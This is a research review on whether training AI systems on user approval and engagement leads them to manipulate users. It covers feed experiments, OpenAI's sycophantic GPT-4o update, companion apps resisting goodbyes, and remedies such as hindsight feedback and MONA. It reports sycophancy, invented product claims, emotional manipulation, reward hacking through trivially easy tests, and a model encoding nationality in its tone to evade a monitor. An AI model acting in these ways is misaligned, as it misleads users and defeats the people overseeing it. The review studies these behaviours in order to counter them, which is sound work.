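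Experiments that assign feeds at random can separate these explanations. Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran one on X for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement, and published it in *Nature* in February 2026. They assigned 4,965 active American users to either the chronological feed or the algorithmic "For You" feed. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

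Some attitudes didn't change. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that switching to the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on their hostility to the other side. People who switched the other way, from the algorithmic to the chronological feed, showed no comparable change in their views.

The researchers attribute this asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The algorithmic feed led users to follow more conservative activists, and many kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, which therefore continued to show those activists' posts. This may also explain why an earlier study of Facebook and the 2020 American election found no measurable effect on political attitudes. According to We Demain's *Algorithme de X*, that study moved people from an algorithmic feed to a chronological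 one, the same switch that had no effect among X users.

In a 2025 experiment described by The News Minute, researchers reordered people's X feeds so they would see fewer posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants' feelings towards their political opponents shifted by more than two points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers said would normally take about three years.

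Together these experiments show that the order of posts can change some political attitudes within weeks, but not that X's software changed people *because* the change would produce more engagement later. Milli and colleagues describe how, in April 2023, a few months before Gauthier's experiment, Twitter's ranking predicted how a user would react to each individual tweet. With such a short horizon, the change in people's politics could easily have been a side effect of showing them posts they would react to. Users did engage more after switching to the algorithmic feed, but it may simply have matched their existing tastes better. The new accounts they followed don't necessarily show that their tastes changed either, since the feed may have introduced them to activists they would always have liked. And because 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, the attitude changes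 come from the minority who weren't, and who may be unusual.

Feeds can also become more provocative even if their readers don't change. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who write posts learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes what is available for everyone to read.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison would address the question directly, by checking whether a recommender would behave differently if its recommendations could not change anyone. Outsiders can't make that comparison on a commercial platform. Carroll and colleagues, in their work on characterising manipulation, note that even Twitter, which published parts of its ranking code, had not released the trained model needed for such an audit, and that a company that found manipulation would damage itself by disclosing it. They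 also report that YouTube, Meta and other platforms seemed to be considering switching to long-term measures of engagement and optimising them with more powerful reinforcement learning. Evidence from feeds that rank one post at a time may therefore reveal little about systems with a stronger incentive to change their users.

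## What has been found in deployed assistants and companion chatbots

Outsiders can rarely tell why a commercial system behaves as it does, because only the company knows how it trained the system. An exception came in spring 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it and published two accounts of what had gone wrong. In this case and the others below, whether the system misled its users or left them worse off is a separate question from whether optimising for their reactions caused this.

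### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI reports that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

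The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones intended to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory and more recent data. One added the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings favour the flattering reply by 3 points. If those ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the flattering reply wins when

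$$3w > 2(1-w),$$

that is, when $w$ is above 40%. Starting from 20%, a change that adds 15 percentage points leaves the honest reply ahead. Two such changes put the flattering reply ahead.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The model did well on the standard test questions, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the approval process. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the new version because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

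That decision also selected for approval. An A/B test can catch many kinds of mistake, but it is a poor check on training that relies on the same judgement, because users who give flattery a thumbs-up in training will probably do so in the test too. The amount of flattery also varies by chance between training runs, so a company that repeatedly releases the version users like best will tend to keep the more flattering versions, even if it never trains on ratings. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year.

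OpenAI's two accounts describe the model's behaviour but do not measure its effects on users. They are better evidence about the cause, because OpenAI knew what it had changed. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. The second describes its explanation as an early assessment. Neither compares models trained with and without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the improvement afterwards does not show which of them was responsible.

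OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might discourage flattery that users soon tire of, but it can also reward influence that takes time to work, as in recommender systems.

### Advice about disputes with other people

GPT-4o was sycophantic before that update, and so were its competitors. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, tested eleven models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. A preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives results for three kinds of prompt:

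- **General requests for advice.** Human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. The models did so much more often.
- **Disputes from a Reddit forum.** The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of them.
- **Potentially harmful actions.** These included deceiving people and behaving irresponsibly. The models endorsed 47% of them.

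The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and criticised the park for not providing bins.

The percentages for general advice and harmful actions include only replies that clearly took a side, which were less than a third of a typical model's replies. The pattern held when the researchers counted the other replies in different ways. The human responses used for comparison came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than the advice most people get from friends.

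The preprint also reports two experiments on how agreement affects people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a chatbot's reply telling them they were either right or wrong. In the second, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. The table compares how the preprint's participants responded to agreeing and disagreeing chatbots.

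| Participants' rating | Imagined dispute | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they had been | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Participants described the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots as objective or fair about equally often, so many did not seem to recognise the flattery. The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain why its users were less willing to apologise or make amends.

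It is less clear whether the flattering chatbot misled participants. The Reddit community had blamed the writer in the imagined disputes, but nobody established who was right in the participants' own conflicts. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so becoming surer was not necessarily a mistake. They had also told the disagreeing chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The live experiment therefore compares approval with condemnation, and participants might have liked a tactful, balanced adviser as much as a flatterer.

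If users do prefer agreement, training can greatly amplify even a slight preference. Suppose they choose an agreeing reply over an honest one 55% of the time. Under the RLHF formula, a reward model fitted to those choices scores the agreeing reply about 0.2 higher. If the model originally agreed half the time and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for straying from its original behaviour, the best trade-off is to agree with probability

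$$\frac{e^{0.2/\beta}}{1+e^{0.2/\beta}}.$$

This is 88% when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 98% when it is 0.05. A preference barely noticeable in individual choices could therefore become a strong habit, unless another part of the reward counteracts it. Cheng and colleagues add that developers have little commercial reason to discourage flattery if it brings people back.

### What users of Claude rated highly

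People may respond differently to a chatbot they have chosen to use than to one in an experiment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would lead a user to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. To protect privacy, Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though this is a loose standard with only four levels.

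Severe cases were rare. The most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any type appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. An average over all conversations is therefore a poor measure of the risk to someone seeking personal advice.

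When the assistant distorted people's beliefs, it usually did so by validating what they already thought, and less often by inventing facts. For example, when some users who feared persecution asked whether they were crazy, the assistant affirmed their fears with words such as "CONFIRMED". Other users sent romantic messages the assistant had written and later regretted it, feeling that the words were not really their own.

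Users showed signs of having adopted and acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking the assistant's advice may never return to say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had higher thumbs-up rates than average. In another test, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the reply with more disempowerment potential. These results support a central step in the argument about approval, since a system trained on such ratings would receive more reward for some conversations that put users at risk. But people who give feedback may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues note that some may truly want to hand over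 their decisions. Some approval may also be justified, as when a user asks for help with a difficult message and likes the result.

The proportion of feedback conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them, because the people giving feedback or their trust in AI may have changed.

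### Delusional spiralling

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas during long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks he came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. A support organisation, the Human Line Project, has documented almost 300 such cases.

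Chandra and colleagues use a mathematical model to ask whether sycophancy could mislead even an ideal Bayesian, someone who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The user is trying to decide between two answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and starts undecided. Each round has four steps:

1. She states an opinion. The more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to state it.
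2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the true answer and a 40% chance of favouring the false one.
3. With probability $\pi$, it makes whatever claim best supports her stated opinion, even if it has to invent one. Otherwise, it truthfully reports one piece of evidence at random.
4. She updates her belief.

In the first version, she assumes that the chatbot is impartial. Each claim then multiplies her odds on the answer it supports by 1.5, so she becomes more than 99% sure of the false answer once she has heard 12 more claims for it than against it. If she leans the wrong way by chance, she states the wrong opinion more often and receives more support for it, even though the chatbot has no goal of convincing her of either answer.

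The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$, and counted how often the user reached 99% confidence in the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened significantly more often when $\pi$ was only 0.1, and in half of conversations when $\pi$ was 1. A chatbot that invented claims at random misled the user less often than one that invented them to agree with her.

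Limiting the chatbot to true claims reduced the problem but did not remove it, because a chatbot can still choose which truths to report. At least one of the two pieces of evidence favours the false answer 64% of the time, and both do 16% of the time. Let $p$ be her confidence in the false answer. If the chatbot always picks the fact that suits her best, she hears more support for the false answer than for the true one, on average, when

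$$0.64p + 0.16(1-p) > 0.5.$$

This happens when $p$ is above about 71%. Beyond that point, true statements tend to push her further from the truth.

The researchers then simulated a user who had been warned how the chatbot chose its claims, but had to work out $\pi$ from its replies. She was misled much less often, although still significantly more often than by an impartial chatbot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, the sycophancy was obvious enough for her to discount the chatbot's claims. A sycophantic chatbot that stuck to true claims misled her more often than one that could lie, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

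Probability theory implies that she can become 99% sure of the false answer in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the values of $\pi$ that she considers equally likely. The warning thus works well in the model. But a small risk can still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

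The model shows that a sycophantic chatbot can lead a person astray even if they are not foolish or engaging in wishful thinking. It does not estimate how often this happens to real users, who reason less perfectly but can also consult a friend or a doctor. Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him, but he continued to spiral. The model also assumes that the chatbot is sycophantic, so it cannot show whether training on feedback made it that way.

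Help Net Security's *Sycophantic chatbots and the harms that build over many chats* describes an analysis of more than 391,000 messages from users who had poor outcomes, which found sycophancy in over 70% of messages. The analysis had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much sycophancy other users encountered. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, cites a finding by Moore and colleagues that conversations tended to continue when chatbots endorsed delusions. If endorsement does prolong conversations, training for engagement would reward it. But users with strong delusions may both talk for longer and draw more endorsement, which could also explain the finding.

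### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times on each of six apps and classified the replies.

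The companion chatbots on PolyBuzz answered 59% of farewells with emotionally manipulative replies aimed at keeping the user in the conversation. The rate was 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, and the average across the five apps was 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot sent one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

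| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complains that it did not get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

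Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Guilt and enjoyment did not explain the effects, although several of the replies seemed designed to cause guilt. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, they repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, and one person whom the companion had "grabbed" offered to talk again after eight that evening.

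These replies fit the definition of manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's judgement, because the users had decided to leave and the companion gave them no good reason to stay. The harm in the experiment was small, since users lost at most a minute or two on average. It could be greater for a lonely person who goes through this every night, but the experiment did not test that.

Training for engagement could easily reinforce these tactics. The simplest rule in the 2023 Chai experiment counted any answer as engagement, even an angry "You can't stop me". Yet of the five apps that used these tactics, Chai used them least often. Its methods may have changed since 2023, but its low rate is a reason not to assume that engagement training explains the differences between apps. The tactics may also harm a company in the long run, since in a final experiment they made people more likely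 to say that they would stop using the app or criticise it to others.

### Which cause explains the behaviour?

Models might please people too much because they imitate human writing, because companies design them to, because users want it, or because training on feedback reinforces it. These causes can also combine.

Imitation of human writing probably contributes to sycophancy, since Claude 2 already showed it before its reinforcement learning began. But imitation alone does not easily explain why the eleven models endorsed people's actions more often than human advisers did, or why GPT-4o changed so suddenly.

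Design seems especially important for companion apps. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, and OpenAI had tried to make GPT-4o supportive. But outsiders who see a companion discourage users from leaving can't tell whether its developers told it to do so or trained it to increase engagement. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion AI, therefore separates harms that researchers have observed from risks they infer from companies' incentives, and treats the latter as hypotheses to test.

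Users also contribute to these behaviours. In the Claude conversations with severe distortions of reality, users often sought out the distortions and built on them. De Freitas and colleagues talked to popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai's users create characters. Some of the clinginess may therefore be what users wrote or chose.

Training on feedback is one way users' wishes change a model. OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence that this training contributed to sycophancy in a deployed assistant. The thumbs-up rates for Claude show that the incentive exists, and the experiments with simulated users show that a model can learn to exploit it. *Characterizing the spiral* still calls the idea that RLHF causes sycophancy a hypothesis.

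The best test of whether training on user feedback leads to manipulation would give real users two versions of an assistant, only one of them trained on their feedback, and compare what the users came to believe and how they fared. Meta's experiment with heart emojis came close because it varied only the weight given to users' reactions, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone was misled.

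Legal cases so far provide little evidence about training. Chandra and colleagues count five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies by late 2025, but lawsuits are allegations. In 2022, according to Help Net Security, a British coroner ruled that content about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, and that the platforms' algorithms had pushed harmful material she had not requested. This ruling on recommender systems establishes harm more firmly than most evidence about chatbots, but it does not show that the algorithms had learned to change or exploit her.

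### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested, and the company soon restored the older model for paying customers. The April update to GPT-4o had lasted only a few days, so it was not the version they missed. Replika users had reacted similarly when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, and some described something like grief.

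Such attachment shows that people valued the system and were hurt by losing it, but not that the system manipulated them, because people also grieve for things that were good for them. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, cite evidence that companion chatbots have supported isolated users and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. They argue that people who lose this support on one platform may look for it on a less regulated one instead of finding human help.

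Attachment also does not show that a system served its users well, since people can miss something that harmed them. The protesters may not have been typical of GPT-4o's users, because those who were indifferent to the change had no reason to complain. To learn whether GPT-4o helped or harmed the people who missed it, researchers would have to follow those people's health, relationships and beliefs over time and compare the results with those of similar people who had not used it.

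## Ways to remove the incentive or limit its effects

Developers can weaken or remove the incentive to manipulate users by helping evaluators judge better, changing what the objective rewards, or keeping users' reactions out of training. If some manipulation persists, they can warn users and measure the effects on them, and regulators can restrict the riskiest products. Most of these remedies depend on a new measure, such as a critic's verdict or a forecast of users' tastes, and a system may learn to exploit that measure instead.

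### Helping evaluators judge

In the effort model, where appearance earned 20% more approval per unit than quality, quality became the better strategy once evaluators caught more than about one fake in six. Modest help for evaluators, such as more time, can therefore change which strategy training rewards. If a careful check catches every fake and a quick one catches none, a developer could make quality the better strategy by carefully checking just over a sixth of outputs, chosen at random. This works only if the system cannot tell which outputs will be checked carefully.

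Giving evaluators better information can help more than giving them more time. Without the lease, an evaluator could spend an hour on the assistant's reply to the tenant and still not know whether it was right.

A *critic model* reads an output and points out possible faults before the evaluator judges it. For instance, if the output says a tenant can leave early, the critic might quote the clause in the lease that rules this out. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers and the evaluator picks the winner. Both methods assume that people recognise an error more easily once it has been pointed out.

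Suppose evaluators catch 10% of fakes on their own, and a critic leads them to catch a tenth of the rest. They now catch 19%, which is enough to make quality win. But suppose the critic also raises plausible objections to good work, so that quality earns only 0.9 per unit instead of 1. Quality then wins only if evaluators catch a larger share of fakes, $c$:

$$c > 1 - \frac{0.9}{1.2} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

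If developers reward a critic model for persuading evaluators, it has a reason to raise false objections, so it is safer to test it on answers whose faults they already know. Debate between models has a similar weakness, because a skilled debater may win with the wrong answer. Judges need something they can check, such as quotations that software has matched to the source text.

### Asking for feedback after the consequences

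Someone who rates advice right after reading it has to predict how it will turn out, and the advice influences that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the evaluator has seen the outcome. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and could expose people to harm, so the evaluator instead sees a language model's simulation of what the user would do next and what would happen.

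Let $s$ be the relevant facts, such as whether a television has the resolution a customer needs, and let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for her. The two kinds of rating are roughly

$$\text{immediate} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $b$ is what the evaluator believes after reading the advice and $P$ is what the simulator considers likely. A chatbot can raise the immediate rating by making $b$ too optimistic. It cannot influence $P$ if the developer keeps the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. An inaccurate simulator will make some ratings wrong, but it won't reward the chatbot for overselling.

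Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer could buy one of three products or nothing. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the customer, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. A suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable product's.

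Llama 3.1 70B simulated the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training smaller Llama models on each task. When the researchers trained a chatbot on immediate ratings, customers became more satisfied while the true value of their decisions fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. When the researchers used hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and true value rose together.

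The researchers then had 200 people each use one of two shopping chatbots, one trained with immediate ratings and the other with hindsight ratings. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and they could return it. Everyone then gave a second rating.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
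|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical. A company that compared these chatbots by users' immediate ratings would have found no reason to prefer the honest one.

This is good evidence that late feedback can reveal harm that early feedback misses. It is weaker evidence about training on real people's feedback, because a language model gave all the ratings used in training. The task's outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate, because a product either has a feature or lacks it, whereas the consequences of marriage advice can't be simulated as reliably.

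Feedback given in hindsight can also miss some failures. Participants who didn't buy anything received no new information before their second rating. If training worked the same way, a chatbot might learn to talk people out of good purchases, much as Williams and colleagues' booking assistant talked a user out of a film festival. Late feedback wouldn't help Alice either, the user whose assistant soothed her until she stopped minding her bad diet, because she would still be satisfied when she gave it.

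### Penalising changes in users' tastes

To protect someone like Alice, a developer could penalise a system for changing what she wants. Carroll and colleagues suggest starting from "safe shifts", which are changes in taste that designers have some reason to trust. The obvious candidates are no change and the changes a random feed would produce. A recommender is then suspect if people value their choices much more highly than they would have after a safe shift.

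A simple version of the penalised score is

$$V_{\text{now}} - \lambda\,(V_{\text{now}} - V_{\text{safe}}),$$

where $V_{\text{now}}$ values the chosen items by users' current tastes, $V_{\text{safe}}$ values the same items by the safe tastes, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. In the team's simulation, the long-horizon recommender scored 7.49 by current tastes and −0.08 by initial tastes, while the one-step recommender scored 5.71 and 1.99. Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender wins by 1.78. But its gap is 7.57, compared with 3.72 for the other, so it loses once $\lambda$ is above about 0.46.

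Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting users' preferences in ways that strayed from shifts they considered safe. By their measure, the one-step recommender did 40% worse than this one, and the long-horizon recommender did a further 35% worse. The penalised recommender still produced engagement.

The method is deliberately cautious because no list of safe shifts can be complete, so it will penalise some changes that do people good. For example, if the safe shift is defined as what would have happened without the program, the method would penalise the change in the student who came to love maths. Designers also have to forecast users' tastes with a model, and a recommender trained against the forecasts could learn to exploit their errors. The team's own forecasting model overrated the long-horizon recommender by a wide margin.

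### Ignoring effects that pass through the user

Another approach leaves users free to change but gives the system no credit for changing them. An ordinary objective counts the clicks that a recommendation earns directly and those it earns by changing the user's tastes. A *path-specific objective* counts only the direct effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, do this by calculating the clicks as if the user's tastes had developed under some default recommendation. If $a$ is the actual recommendation, $\bar a$ the default, and $T$ the tastes that result from each, the two objectives are

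$$\text{ordinary: } C(a, T(a)), \qquad \text{path-specific: } C(a, T(\bar a)).$$

Take the earlier example of neutral content, provocative content that changes users' tastes, and clickbait that loses their trust. Suppose the default is neutral content and the horizon is four weeks.

| Content | Actual clicks | Ignoring changes in taste | Ignoring changes in taste and trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 20 | 20 |
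| Provocative | 27 | 12 | 12 |
| Clickbait | 16 | 16 | 28 |

Once the objective ignores changes in taste, provocative content counts for only its initial 3 clicks every week, so the system chooses neutral content, which gets 5. If the objective also ignores changes in trust, the system chooses clickbait, which counts for its initial 7 because destroying trust no longer lowers the score. Designers therefore have to choose carefully which effects to leave out. In their experiment, Farquhar and colleagues left out effects on readers' preferences but kept effects on their loyalty to the service, because they considered it acceptable to earn loyalty by serving people well.

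"Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The paper's method removes a system's incentive to influence such beliefs, but the system may still influence them by accident, so the method also requires that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

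A small example in the paper shows the difference. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, but someone is standing on the short path. Pushing him into the river and taking that path earns 10 points, while the long way earns 1. The path-specific objective calculates the agent's score as if the person were still on the path, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and goes the long way. But if he falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

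In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender, the method slowed the change in readers' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations had some effect, because the simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw. An accurate recommender changes their tastes more than a random one does, even when it has no incentive to, because it shows them the same topics repeatedly.

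Nobody can observe how a user's tastes would have developed under recommendations she never received. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone generally can't establish these effects beyond a single step, so designers need further assumptions or a simulation of users. The system can then exploit errors in that simulation, as it can with the forecasts of taste.

The method also doesn't determine which influences are good. An AI maths tutor is scored on what a student learns, so an objective that ignored every effect produced by changing her mind would give it no reason to teach. Its designers could count gains in her knowledge and ignore changes in how much she wants praise, which seems sensible but depends on their own view of what a good teacher should change.

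### Shortening the horizon

A short horizon discourages slow influence on users but can reward clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefit without the drawback. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system optimises only the reward for its current step, but that reward includes an overseer's opinion of how useful the step will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model. If $r_t$ is the immediate reward at step $t$ and $A_t$ the overseer's approval, the two kinds of training maximise

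$$\text{ordinary: } r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A_t.$$

On first-week clicks alone, clickbait scores highest with 7 points, ahead of neutral content with 5 and provocative content with 3. Suppose an editor expects clickbait to reduce readers' trust in the feed and deducts 4 points, so that neutral content scores highest. This works only if she bases her approval on her own prediction. If she instead awarded points for the clicks that actually followed, provocative content would gain another 9 points for its advantage over neutral content in the next three weeks, bringing it to 12 and restoring the incentive to change people.

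The researchers tested MONA on tasks in which an early step could make a later one easier to exploit. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and it earned reward for writing correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write very simple tests that even bad code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training, but its code did better on thorough held-out tests.

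In another task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. It described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, writing the summary earned no credit for the decision that followed, and the model did not learn to encode nationality this way.

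These results suggest that a developer can prevent some tricks without being able to recognise them. *AI Deception*, a 2025 survey with the same main title as Park and colleagues' paper, makes the common argument that safeguards put selection pressure on models and push them towards subtler deception. The hidden code in the loan task probably wasn't a result of such pressure, although the monitor penalised any mention of nationality and failed to catch the code. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They think it was already disposed not to mention nationality before training began.

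Farquhar and colleagues also report a result that counts against hindsight feedback. When they based approval for a summary on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the model again learned to hide nationality in the tone. Feedback based on outcomes can therefore reward a multi-step trick, even when the feedback comes from a separate model. Liang and colleagues' remedy conflicts with MONA here, because it shows the evaluator what happened, while MONA relies on her not using that information. Hindsight seems better suited to a shopping assistant, whose false claims the user discovers after one purchase, and a short horizon to a feed that could influence a person for months.

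Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy, because a flattering reply can win approval in a single step. The system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful its current step will be. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer would not understand. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a brilliant move that top players first took for a blunder, and a program trained with MONA would probably never learn such a move. For this reason, the researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they think developers can still monitor and correct.

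MONA discourages good teaching less than a penalty for changing people does. An overseer who understands why a difficult exercise will help a student can approve it, so an AI tutor still has a reason to set it. But the tutor will learn only methods that the overseer already recognises as good teaching.

### Keeping users' reactions out of training

The most direct remedy is to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, replies and return visits. Meta's chatbot would not have learned to say needless goodbyes if it had not been rewarded for receiving hearts. The developer would still depend on paid evaluators, who have weaknesses of their own, but the system could no longer learn from the reactions of its most susceptible users.

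Excluding user reactions from training loses information, because users know things that evaluators don't. For example, only a tenant can report that her landlord refused to let her leave. A compromise is to use reactions for diagnosis. A thumbs-down could prompt staff to examine a conversation, work out what went wrong and base the correction on the facts rather than on what would have pleased the user. If staff simply change whatever draws a thumbs-down, they are optimising for approval manually. Praised conversations deserve examination too, because successful flattery produces few complaints.

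User reactions can also return through decisions about which version to release. Suppose a company trains five candidates for each release without any user feedback, then ships the one that users like best in a trial. Suppose also that the candidates' ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with how much they flatter. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen version will be about

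$$0.3 \times 1.16 \approx 0.35$$

standard deviations more flattering than the average candidate. If the company builds each release on the last and the candidates keep varying by the same amount, five releases add up to about 1.7 standard deviations. No rating ever entered the training data.

A company can reduce this drift by using trials to reject bad versions rather than to choose the most popular one, and by not releasing any version that fails a separate sycophancy test. OpenAI had no such test among its release checks in April 2025, when it shipped the flattering version of GPT-4o. If developers keep adjusting models until they pass a fixed test, they start optimising for that test too. Standard tests can also miss harm, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation, where ordinary safety training improved the model's scores but the model kept harming susceptible users.

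### Showing people how a chatbot is influencing them

Users may still be able to resist a manipulative system after it reaches the public. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) built an interface called DISARM that labels manipulative replies during a conversation. A small tag shows whether a reply applies emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the tag highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic and explains what hidden aim it may serve. A summary in the style of a nutrition label shows how often the chatbot has used such tactics.

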